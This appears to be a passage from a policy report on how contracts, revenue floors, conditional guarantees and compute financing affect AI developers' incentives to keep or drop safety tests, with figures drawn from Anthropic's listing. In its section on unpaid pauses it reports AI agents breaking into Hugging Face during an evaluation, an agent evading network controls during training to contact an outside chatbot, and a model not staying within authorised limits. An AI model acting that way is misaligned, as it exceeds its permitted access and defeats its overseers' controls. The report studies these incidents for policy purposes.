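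Dropping an expensive safety test could easily meet this definition. Suppose one developer bid $50 million, including $10 million for testing, and a rival that planned the same tests bid $52 million and lost. If the agency later excused the winner from testing without lowering the price, the winner would keep the $10 million it had budgeted for tests. The rival could complain that it would have bid $42 million on those terms.

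But this protection depends largely on a competitor finding out and going to court, and a competitor that wants to drop its own tests may prefer not to object. Article 72 also protects only competition, so the agency could lawfully buy a less safe system if it held a new competition without the test. Most sensitive military purchases fall under a separate EU directive or outside the procurement rules altogether.

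Article 72 lets the parties make changes that a clear and precise review clause allows, and some changes that a diligent authority could not have foreseen. An AI contract could therefore let them replace a test that a new model makes useless, provided the review clause says when they can replace it and what kind of replacement they can choose.

Chile's 2010 concession law set up a technical panel that can judge the reasons for a contract change, and renegotiation fell sharply after the law passed. The panel is made up of lawyers, engineers and a specialist in economics or finance. It gives recommendations on disputes between the ministry and the concession firm, but neither side has to follow them. An AI version would need members who could test models themselves and who didn't depend on the agency or the developer for work. It might also need the power to block a change, as the Food and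 Drug Administration could block VaxGen's trial, because both sides could want to ignore its advice.

The law's rule on competitive tenders for extra work would do less to protect safety terms, because a developer seeking to drop a test wants to do less work.

Publishing safety terms would help outsiders notice when they changed. The public record of OpenAI's 2025 award shows changes to its end date and value, but not the text of its safety terms. If the Pentagon had to publish every change to a safety term, OpenAI and its critics would not still be arguing about whether the signed contract called for models with "minimal refusal rates". Some military terms must stay secret, but an agency could still announce that it had weakened one and show the text to a congressional committee or an independent reviewer. Publication wouldn't stop a change if nobody with influence objected.

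All of these rules could also delay useful corrections. If a developer replaces its model every four months and a panel takes three months to approve a new test, the test would be in use for only one month before the next model arrived. During the three-month wait, the developer would keep running the old test, which might miss the model's most dangerous abilities. Strict limits on amendments might also have delayed changes to OpenAI's surveillance clause, which the company and the Pentagon rewrote within days.

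A safety term could therefore let the parties strengthen it immediately by agreement but require outside approval to weaken it. The parties could also keep running an old test alongside a new one while a panel decided whether to drop it, which would cost more for a few months but leave no gap in testing. The hardest cases would be changes that strengthen one protection and weaken another, such as a new test that detects more cyberattack abilities but fewer biological ones. These should also need outside approval, because the parties would be tempted to call them improvements.

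## What a revenue floor would change in a developer's decision

Requiring outside approval can stop a developer and an agency from dropping a safety test, but it doesn't reduce the developer's desire to drop it. Guaranteed revenue might reduce it, depending on how the guarantee works. The comparison of three guarantees below was derived for this report rather than taken from published work, and its figures are invented.

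Suppose a safety obligation delays a developer's new model. The developer expects revenue of $8 billion next year if it keeps the obligation and $10 billion if it drops it, with the same costs either way. Without a revenue guarantee, it gains $2 billion by dropping the obligation.

### A committed purchase

A government might promise to pay for $3 billion of services on top of these sales, whether or not the developer kept the obligation. The developer would then receive $11 billion if it kept the obligation and $13 billion if it dropped it, so it would still gain $2 billion by dropping it. The guaranteed $3 billion doesn't change this gain because the developer receives it either way, and the same would be true of any other fixed amount.

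The purchase can make a difference if the developer is short of cash. Suppose it has to pay $9 billion in bills and debts next year and can't borrow more. If it keeps the obligation, it earns only $8 billion and fails, which would cost it far more than $2 billion. A committed purchase that brought in another $1 billion after costs would let it pay its bills with the obligation in place. It would still gain $2 billion by dropping the obligation, but it would no longer need that money to survive.

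A committed purchase can even give a developer slightly more reason to skip a test if the government pays only on delivery, as in VaxGen's vaccine contract. If a developer receives $3 billion when it hands over a finished model, a three-month test delays that payment, which costs the developer $60 million at an interest rate of 8 per cent.

### A revenue floor

Under a revenue floor, the state's bill depends on how much the developer earns from its customers. If an obligation reduces those earnings, the state makes up some or all of the difference.

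| Floor ($ billion) | Developer's income if it keeps the obligation | Developer's income if it drops it | Developer gains by dropping it | State saves if the developer drops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 2 |

The state and the developer together gain $2 billion from dropping the obligation in every row, because the floor only moves money between them and their combined total is always what the customers paid. A floor between $8 billion and $10 billion divides the gain between them, and a floor above $10 billion gives all of it to the state.

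With a floor of $12 billion, the developer has no reason to ask for a change. But the state owes $4 billion if the obligation stays and $2 billion if it goes, so officials could halve their bill by waiving it. The state, which was supposed to enforce the obligation, now has an incentive to reopen the contract. The developer has no financial reason to refuse, and if it had other reasons, a small payment would probably be enough to persuade it.

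The $9 billion floor may be the most dangerous of the three because both the developer and the state gain from dropping the obligation. Without a floor, the state saves no money by agreeing to drop it.

A state that properly weighed public safety might resist dropping the obligation. If dropping it exposed the public to expected harm of $5 billion, the joint gain of $2 billion would not justify it. But the harm might never happen, or might happen under a later government, whereas the saving would appear in this year's budget. The state could give control of the test to a body that doesn't pay for the floor, although the finance ministry could still pressure that body.

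A floor also doesn't remove all of the developer's reasons to renegotiate. It doesn't make the test any cheaper to run, and if an earlier release would win customers who stay for years, the developer would still earn revenue from them after the guarantee expires.

The floor has no effect when sales are strong. Suppose good and weak years are equally likely, and in a good year the developer would earn $16 billion with the obligation and $20 billion without it. The $12 billion floor would remove the $2 billion gain from dropping the obligation in a weak year but leave the $4 billion gain in a good one. The developer would therefore gain an average of $2 billion by dropping the obligation, compared with $3 billion without the floor. Commercial races to release a new model probably happen mostly in good years.

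### A conditional floor

The threat of losing a conditional floor deters a developer from breaking its obligation when

aL > G

where a is the chance that the state enforces the condition, L is the guaranteed profit that the developer would lose, and G is its gain from breaking the obligation.

Suppose a developer would gain $400 million by skipping a required test but would lose $1.2 billion of guaranteed profit if the state enforced the condition. If the chance of enforcement is 25 per cent, the expected loss is $300 million and the developer skips the test. At 50 per cent, the expected loss is $600 million and the developer runs it. The threat deters the developer only if the chance of enforcement is above one in three.

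That is hard to achieve, because the state must discover the breach, then decide to withhold the money, and then win if the developer sues. If the chances of these steps are, for example, 70, 60 and 80 per cent, the overall chance of enforcement is about 34 per cent, which is barely enough.

Economists have used the same reasoning to explain wages. Gary Becker and George Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed discouraging police officers and inspectors from taking bribes by paying them more than they could earn elsewhere, so they would lose money if dismissed. Officials would post a bond when they joined, in return for the higher pay, and receive a pension at the end if they had not been caught misbehaving. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, applied a similar idea to firms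 that can't watch their workers all the time. In their model, a worker makes an effort only if the chance of being caught shirking, multiplied by the loss from being fired, is at least as large as the effort saved.

In both models, a job disciplines people only to the extent that it beats their next-best option. A government contract works the same way. If an agency commits to buying $6 billion of services at a 20 per cent profit, and the developer could sell the same capacity to other customers at a 15 per cent profit, losing the contract would reduce its profit by only $300 million, from $1.2 billion to $900 million. Even if enforcement were certain, that loss would not outweigh a $400 million gain from breaking the contract's conditions. A conditional purchase at market prices therefore does little to deter a developer that has other customers waiting.

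A conditional top-up has a similar weakness. A developer that expects revenue of $16 billion loses almost nothing when it forfeits a $12 billion floor. A conditional committed purchase at a generous price would keep its value in a good year, so it would discourage a race better. However, the government would have to pay that price every year.

The threat weakens as a contract runs out. If the developer earns the $1,200 million in four yearly payments of $300 million, it has only $300 million left to lose in the final year, less than it would gain by skipping the test. Becker and Stigler's pension deals with this by saving a large payment for the end. An agency could do the same by holding back part of each year's payment until the developer completes its last test.

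A bond would also save public money, because the state would not have to pay the developer extra to meet its obligation. The developer could deposit $1,200 million at the start and get it back with interest if it complied. A large company could probably raise the money, but a smaller one might not be able to bid. Both would have to trust the state not to invent a breach to keep the deposit.

### A state that needs its supplier

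The main objection to conditional floors is that a state that depends on a developer won't enforce them, which is another case of the soft budget constraint. Suppose a developer breaches the condition. The agency thinks enforcing it is worth $300 million in better behaviour later, but would suffer $800 million of disruption if the developer responded by withdrawing its model, so it doesn't enforce the condition. If the developer can predict this, the amount of revenue at stake won't affect its decision.

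A larger guarantee could make the problem worse. If skipping the test puts $600 million at risk and the chance of enforcement is 70 per cent, the developer's expected loss is $420 million, slightly more than the $400 million it would gain. If the state doubled the guarantee, the developer might come to rely on the money so heavily that withholding it would endanger the company, and officials who needed the model would hesitate to do so. If the chance of enforcement then fell to 30 per cent, the expected loss would fall to $360 million, and the developer would skip the test.

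The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows that a dependent customer sometimes carries out a threat. But the Pentagon did so to gain freedom from use restrictions. An agency that enforced a safety obligation would accept the same disruption to get a model that arrived later or refused more requests. Hegseth's January strategy treated testing as a possible obstacle to speed, so his department would probably not do this often.

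Smaller penalties might be easier to use. An agency could divide $1,200 million into 12 monthly payments of $100 million and withhold them one at a time until the developer produced its test results, while continuing to use and pay for the model. Officials in California already make modest deductions of this kind from payments to highway contractors. The penalty would outweigh a $400 million gain only if the developer expected to lose more than four payments, so the agency would have to keep withholding them for months.

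A state with several suppliers is tempted instead to declare that the developer has broken the obligation, because it then owes nothing under the revenue floor. If the floor were $4 billion, the state would save all of it. A conditional floor therefore needs a judge who neither uses the model nor funds the payment.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

These calculations assume that developers weaken safety commitments to make or save money. Anthropic's change to its published safety policy is a partial test of that assumption, because the company explained its reasons at length. The policy is voluntary, however, so changing it is not renegotiation.

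In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they did not. It removed that pledge on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, points out that the company kept all its existing safeguards. The paper also notes that a footnote in the old policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its standards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protections. Even before the change, Williams and Freund thought the company was unlikely to pause.

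Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research. The policy said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in an interview quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone".

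A revenue floor would address only part of this argument. It could pay for safety researchers during a pause, but it couldn't give them a frontier model to study, and it wouldn't slow any rival. Anthropic also didn't seem to be running out of cash. It raised $30 billion from investors in the same month, according to The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026).

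A simple example with two rival developers shows how a guarantee could reduce the competitive pressure to skip a safety test. Each earns $10 billion if both run the test or both skip it. If only one skips it, that company earns $10.4 billion and the other earns $9.6 billion. Each therefore gains $400 million by skipping the test, whatever the other does. A conditional guarantee of $1.2 billion, with an even chance of enforcement, would persuade a developer to run the test. But if the government offered the guarantee to only one developer, the other would skip the test and take some of that developer's customers, as Anthropic said it feared. If both had the guarantee, both would run the test and neither would fall behind. A law that applied to both could do the same without the guarantee, if its penalties were large enough and the state enforced them.

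Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay also depend on competitors. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own until it no longer has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all relevant rivals can show they have contained catastrophic risk, but Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither promise has a revenue condition. The July 2026 version of the policy kept the appendix on competitors.

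Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a different account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that presents his own views, not the company's. His main complaint is that the old policy was badly designed, and he does not think of the race to build powerful AI as a coordination problem. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect those models from state-backed attackers by then except by pausing, potentially for years, or restricting them so much that the effect would be similar. He also doubted that a pause would alert the world to the danger, because the evidence would probably be too unclear to prove that the risk was high, and others would accuse Anthropic of crying wolf.

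Karnofsky does take money into account. He wants policies to achieve as much risk reduction as possible "per unit of business pain". He says he doesn't value business goals for their own sake, but expects very costly rules to provoke a backlash or lead staff to follow their letter and ignore their purpose. A revenue floor could reduce the business pain of a delay, so someone who reasoned this way might accept more demanding obligations. This is probably the best support for a guarantee in the episode, but the guarantee would have to be very large to cover a pause of several years.

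Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy that a conditional floor would share. Reaching a higher threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. If a developer will lose $1,200 million when its own tests show that a model is too dangerous to release, it has a strong reason to choose easy tests or interpret doubtful results generously. Raising the amount at stake deters open breaches but makes honest reports more expensive. The state could reduce this problem by still paying a developer that reports a bad result and delays the model, and withholding the money only if the developer hides the result or releases the model anyway.

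Some coverage connected the policy change with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* noted that Anthropic announced the change in the same week as Hegseth's deadline, and Futurism also found the timing hard to overlook. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year, which makes it unlikely that the deadline caused it. The Pentagon was also demanding a different change, the removal of two use restrictions, which Anthropic refused.

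### Pauses that nobody paid for

Later in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their work at a cost to themselves, and neither announced any government guarantee in return. In July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported that August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

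In September an OpenAI agent got around network controls during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped the affected run and paused other training and tool use involving its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

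These incidents probably reduced G. A company whose agents have just attacked another business has less to gain by releasing the next model quickly, because another attack could bring lawsuits, regulation or the loss of customers. A revenue floor that replaced the income from those customers would weaken this incentive to delay.

Anthropic slowed down in November without pointing to an incident of its own. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company moved the start of its next model's training from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wrote that the six-week training delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular risk, and that the company was suffering "costly delays". Anthropic used the time to move technical staff to safety and security work. It also said it would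 wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in a sequel to his September essay calling for a slowdown. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the sequel as "Part Two". Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Share prices move for many reasons, so a single rise is weak evidence, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

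The company had listed its shares 11 days earlier and raised $81.3 billion, so it could easily afford to wait. That fits the idea that developers with plenty of cash are more willing to accept delays. But Anthropic had also just raised a lot of money when it dropped its pledge in February, so cash alone can't explain both decisions.

A more likely difference is that Anthropic chose to delay in November, whereas the old pledge could have forced it to. A safety obligation in a contract is more like the pledge. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance it would choose to run a future test without a contract, and a 20 per cent chance that circumstances would make the test cost it $2 billion. Agreeing to be bound would then have an expected cost of $400 million, so a government would have to offer at least that much for the developer to give up its freedom to decide later.

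### How large a floor would have to be

Anthropic's listing documents allow rough estimates of the size of these guarantees. The table uses figures reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating profit or loss ($ billion) |
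|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.39 | −2.98 |
| 2025 | 4.59 | −8.06 |
| January–March 2026 | 4.73 | −1.67 |
| April–June 2026 | 11.56 | +0.97 |
| July–September 2026 | 16.96 | −0.57 |

The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of it came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments. The operating results are a better guide to whether its sales cover its running costs.

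Anthropic's revenue is still growing too fast for a conventional floor to matter. At its third-quarter pace, the company would earn about $68 billion a year. Even a floor at 90 per cent of that, about $61 billion, would cost the state nothing unless revenue fell.

A revenue floor would remove the developer's gain from dropping an obligation only if it were at least as high as the developer's revenue without the obligation. Suppose Anthropic's annual revenue would be $68 billion without a safety delay and 10 per cent lower with one. The state would need to set the floor at $68 billion and would then pay Anthropic about $6.8 billion, which it could avoid by waiving the delay. If Anthropic's customers left, the state could owe up to $68 billion, roughly 7 per cent of the US defence budget and 340 times the ceiling on Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon agreement.

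A guarantee meant only to keep the company solvent could be much smaller, at least on recent results. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was equivalent to about $2.3 billion a year, so a committed purchase that produced that much profit would have covered it. But the amount needed could rise quickly, because the company has to pay about $70 billion under its spending commitments, nearly all for computing, in the 12 months after September (The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*). That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace.

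The effect of a conditional floor depends on how much the developer would gain by breaking the obligation. At the third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns about $7.8 billion in six weeks. A six-week delay would cost it much less than that, because customers could keep using its existing models. The next table shows how much guaranteed profit the company would need at stake if it lost 5, 10 or 25 per cent of its revenue during the delay. The table treats all lost revenue as lost profit, which somewhat exaggerates the gain from avoiding the delay.

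| Revenue lost during a six-week delay | Gain from avoiding the delay | Profit at stake needed if the chance of enforcement is 50% | Profit at stake needed if the chance is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 10% | $0.8 billion | $1.6 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 25% | $2.0 billion | $3.9 billion | $7.8 billion |

The $200 million Pentagon ceiling would be too small in every case, even if it were all profit and the government were certain to enforce the condition. To put much more at stake, an agency would have to become one of Anthropic's biggest customers. According to Financial Express, the five largest supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $2.2 billion a year each. If a government spent that much, and 20 per cent of it was profit Anthropic could not earn elsewhere, the company would have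 about $440 million a year at stake. That would outweigh the smallest gain in the table only if the chance of enforcement were above 90 per cent. A five-year contract would initially put about $2.2 billion at stake, enough to cover the case of a 10 per cent loss of revenue with an even chance of enforcement, but the amount would shrink each year unless the agency held some of it back.

Lost sales during a delay may also be a poor measure of what a developer thinks it has to lose. After its listing, Anthropic's market value settled at about $1.3 trillion, so a 1 per cent fall would cost its shareholders $13 billion. A developer that expected a delay to damage its long-term position could have a far stronger reason to avoid the delay than the table shows. But the rise in Anthropic's shares in November suggests that a company can sometimes delay its next model without hurting its market value.

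Conditional guarantees look more affordable for smaller developers. A company with annual revenue of $100 million would lose about $0.6 million if a delay cut its sales by 5 per cent for six weeks, so $1.2 million of guaranteed profit would deter it if there were an even chance of enforcement. A government could offer that much within an ordinary contract. But a small company is less likely to build the most capable models unless it has raised far more from investors than it earns from customers. In that case, its investors' hopes will probably influence it more than a guarantee of this size.

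## Whether committed compute would work differently from guaranteed revenue

A frontier developer's computing bill stays much the same when sales fall or a model is late. Instead of guaranteeing the developer's revenue, a state could take on part of that bill. It could buy AI services or capacity from the developer, guarantee what the developer owes a cloud company or lender, or supply computers for the developer to use. The choice affects who pays for idle or outdated machines, and whether the state can withhold its help from a developer that breaks a safety obligation.

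### Bills that fall due during a delay

Anthropic buys much of its computing under take-or-pay contracts, so it pays for an agreed amount whether or not it uses it. It has committed to spend at least $111.1 billion with Google by July 2033, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on a draft of the company's prospectus. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote. Its $110 billion commitment to Amazon has similar terms, and it can get out of a $31.4 billion commitment to Microsoft only if Microsoft seriously breaches the agreement.

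Anthropic's income is much less certain, because most customers pay for what they use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. New models bring in much of the usage, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. If Anthropic holds a model back for more testing, it has to keep paying its bills while it waits for the income.

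Some of Anthropic's financing also penalises slow sales. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for lease payments. The interest rate rises from 9 to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which relays Fortune. On the full amount, the increase would cost an extra $1.7 billion a year. Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports that certain defaults could also make a large part of the lease payments due at once.

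Anthropic still has enough money to wait for now. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit at the end of September, and it raised another $107.3 billion in November through its listing and a private share sale, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concluded from the October prospectus that the company would not slow down alone. A month later, Anthropic postponed its next training run by six weeks despite its enormous commitments.

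The pressure could grow as suppliers deliver more of the capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once that happens. Six weeks at that rate would cost about $12 billion. Most of the computers would still serve customers or run research during a delay, so only part of that money would be wasted. But Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out that if the capacity arrives before the demand, Anthropic has to pay for idle machines even without a delay.

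### What the two developers have promised to pay

Press reports often add together signed contracts, spending limits and plans, although a developer can drop a plan for nothing.

| Developer | Amount | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $900.9 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, November 2026 | Signed, but partly cancellable |
| Anthropic | $441.7 billion | Computing contracts that it generally cannot cancel | Binding |
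| OpenAI | $730.4 billion | Computing contracts at face value, including spending limits | Signed, mostly on unpublished terms |
| OpenAI | $856 billion | Computing forecast shown to investors in July 2026 | Plan |
| OpenAI | $1.4 trillion | Altman's 2025 figure for 30 gigawatts of computing | Plan |

Anthropic's total comes from its prospectus. About half is due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and the company has made further deals worth $150 billion to $175 billion without fixed dollar commitments. The $441.7 billion comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of published contracts by AIStockWire, a small newsletter. It excludes data-centre leases. Anthropic can end some of these leases, and some depend on the landlord obtaining permits or finance. International Business Times UK's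 *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warned that an earlier press estimate of $807 billion mixed binding and potential spending.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its obligations are much harder to establish. The Straits Times' *OpenAI signs $12.9 billion computing deal with Nvidia challenger Cerebras* reports the $1.4 trillion figure. OpenAI then gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion in February 2026 and raised it to $856 billion in July, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) cites a December Wall Street Journal figure of around $750 billion through the end of the decade.

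That is close to AIStockWire's total for OpenAI's signed contracts. But the published documents do not show whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of those contracts, so nobody outside the companies can work out how much it would owe if it stopped buying.

### Three ways to take on the cost

| | Buy from the developer | Guarantee its bill | Supply computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the state's money | The developer | The cloud company or lender, if the developer fails to pay | Whoever builds or rents out the computers |
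| Who pays for unused capacity | The state for what it ordered, the developer for the rest | The developer, then the state after a default | The state |
| Who loses when hardware ages | The developer | The developer, then the state and perhaps lenders after a default | The state |
| What the state can do about a broken safety obligation | Stop paying | Keep a deposit or refuse further guarantees | Cut off access |

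If a state buys AI services from a developer, the developer can use the income to pay its cloud bill. The state pays for its full order even if its staff barely use the system. It also risks overpaying if newer chips make the same service cheaper to run while its price stays fixed. The state could stop paying after a breach, but that threat is weak while other customers are waiting. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has more demand than it can serve.

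Private companies already guarantee Anthropic's bills. The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*, citing the Financial Times, describes a $35 billion deal from June. Anthropic had no credit rating and banks would not lend it that much, so a company created for the deal used investors' money to buy Google-designed chips and leased them to Anthropic. Broadcom promised to protect most of the investors.

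Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that if Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. The sale money goes to the investors first, and Broadcom covers any shortfall on the senior debt, up to a reported $29 billion. In a $63 billion deal that followed in October, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5 per cent of the outstanding lease payments and the value of the equipment. If Anthropic still owed $40 billion and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion.

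Broadcom therefore loses more if the chips lose value quickly. TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Broadcom, 63 miliardi per Anthropic* notes that a working chip can lose much of its value when a newer one does the same job more cheaply. Broadcom expects its exposure under the October deal, at most $43 billion, to fall to zero as Anthropic makes five years of payments, but the chips could lose value faster than the debt shrinks. An analyst quoted by UA.News also thinks Google's specialised chips would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's.

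A state that gave the same guarantee would protect the lenders directly. The developer would get cheaper or larger loans at signing, before it had kept any of its safety promises. The state could not sensibly reserve the right to cancel the guarantee if the developer skipped a test, because lenders could then lose their protection through no fault of their own and would charge more interest from the start.

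A deposit could solve this problem. Anthropic has already put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, according to Business Standard. A state could ask a developer for a similar deposit and keep it if the developer broke its safety obligation, while protecting the lenders in either case. But a developer that needs a guarantee may not have enough cash to spare for a large deposit.

Supplying computers gives the state the most direct control, because it can switch off the developer's access without first recovering any money. That would be easier to do with computers used for training than with ones that serve hospitals or government offices. The state might also reserve the computers for safety tests. But Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it could run tests it had already planned on the state's computers and move its own to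 training. The reservation would add to safety work only if the developer used it for tests it would not otherwise have run.

### A release delayed by three months

Suppose a developer leases computers for $100 million a month. Its existing models earn $70 million a month after all other costs, and a new model would raise that to $110 million. A required safety test would delay the release by three months. The table shows the developer's profit or loss over those months under different arrangements.

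| Arrangement ($ million) | If it runs the test | If it skips the test | Gain from skipping | State pays if it runs the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer can return $30 million of capacity a month | 0 | +30 | 30 | 0 |
| Take-or-pay, no guarantee | −90 | +30 | 120 | 0 |
| Take-or-pay, state covers any shortfall | 0 | +30 | 30 | 90 |
| Take-or-pay, state repays lenders after a default | −90 | +30 | 120 | 0, unless the developer defaults |

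The take-or-pay contract makes skipping the test four times as profitable, because the developer can no longer return the computers it had reserved for the new model. If the state covers the shortfall, the developer's gain from skipping the test falls back to $30 million. But, as with a revenue floor, officials could then save $90 million by waiving the test.

The state could limit its bill by paying only for delays that an independent tester had ordered. Otherwise, a developer whose model was late for ordinary engineering reasons would have an incentive to blame safety. As with a conditional floor, the tester should not work for the department that pays.

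A guarantee that protects only lenders does little for a developer facing this choice. If the developer has $50 million in cash and can't borrow more, it runs out of money during the second month. The state then repays the lenders, but the developer has defaulted and may lose its computers. It would probably skip the test to avoid that. With $200 million in cash, it could survive the delay but would still be $120 million better off skipping the test.

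A committed purchase that brought in another $30 million a month after costs would also prevent the shortfall, as would $30 million a month of free computing that replaced part of the lease. Neither would change the $120 million gain unless the state could take the benefit away. If a year of free computing remained after the breach, the developer would have $360 million at stake, and an even chance of losing it would be enough to deter the breach.

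The developer could instead negotiate a right to return capacity, though its supplier would want a higher price. A right to cancel the whole contract would not help much with a short delay. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic's original May 2026 agreement with SpaceX allowed either company to leave with 90 days' notice. The companies have since enlarged their arrangements to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If the same notice period applied to all of it, Anthropic would owe more than $9 billion before it could stop paying, and a six-week delay would be over by then. SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, could use the same right to withdraw computing from Anthropic, its competitor.

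### Cheaper finance and larger commitments

A guarantee can encourage a developer to take on a larger bill. In the June deal, one class of the debt that Broadcom supports pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the unsupported debt pays 8.5 per cent. Payments of $10 billion a year for five years would repay about $39 billion of borrowing at 8.5 per cent, or about $42 billion at 5.75 per cent. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the guarantee, because investors in the unsupported debt are also later in line for repayment. The guarantee probably mattered more because it made such a large loan possible.

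In the delayed-release example, the state might agree to cover up to $90 million of any shortfall. Because of this guarantee, the developer might lease $130 million of computers a month instead of $100 million, expecting to recover the extra cost once the new model is out. A three-month delay would then leave it $180 million short. The state would pay $90 million and the developer would lose the other $90 million, the same amount it would have lost with the smaller lease and no guarantee. The developer would be no better able to wait, and the state would have helped it lease more computers for building advanced models.

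The state could require the developer to limit its other commitments while the guarantee lasts, but a company whose rivals were still expanding would find that hard to accept. Guaranteeing payment also would not ensure that the computers arrive. Some of Anthropic's suppliers depend on outside finance, and the company warns that they might deliver late, charge more or not deliver at all, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*.

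### The dispute over a federal backstop

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, argued for this kind of guarantee at a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November 2025. She suggested that banks, private investors and perhaps government could support the financing of AI computing, and used the word "backstop". She said a guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and let a company borrow more against its equipment. That extra borrowing could leave a developer with a larger bill.

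Friar withdrew the suggestion within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one of the country's leading developers failed, others would take its place. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories, which would support its suppliers.

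OpenAI had nevertheless asked the White House that October to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to cover AI data centres. A tax credit lowers the cost of building but does not oblige the government to pay if the developer defaults. Altman also suggested that governments might build and own a reserve of computing power and decide how to use it. That would be closest to supplying computing power instead of money, and it could leave the government with the gains as well as the risks.

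OpenAI floated the guarantee and then disowned it, so the dispute left no contract to study. Sacks's answer would weaken the soft budget constraint if developers believe it. But he was speaking about OpenAI as one of several competitors, not about a supplier that a department could not replace.

### Guarantees from suppliers

Nvidia has made a binding promise that is closer to a state buying spare capacity. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips, told US regulators in September 2025 that Nvidia must buy any data-centre capacity CoreWeave doesn't sell to other customers until April 2032. The order had an initial value of $6.3 billion, and CoreWeave has to make the capacity available as agreed. This moves part of the risk of weak demand to Nvidia, which also owned shares in CoreWeave. The promise protects CoreWeave, but an AI developer renting from it would still have to pay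 its own bill.

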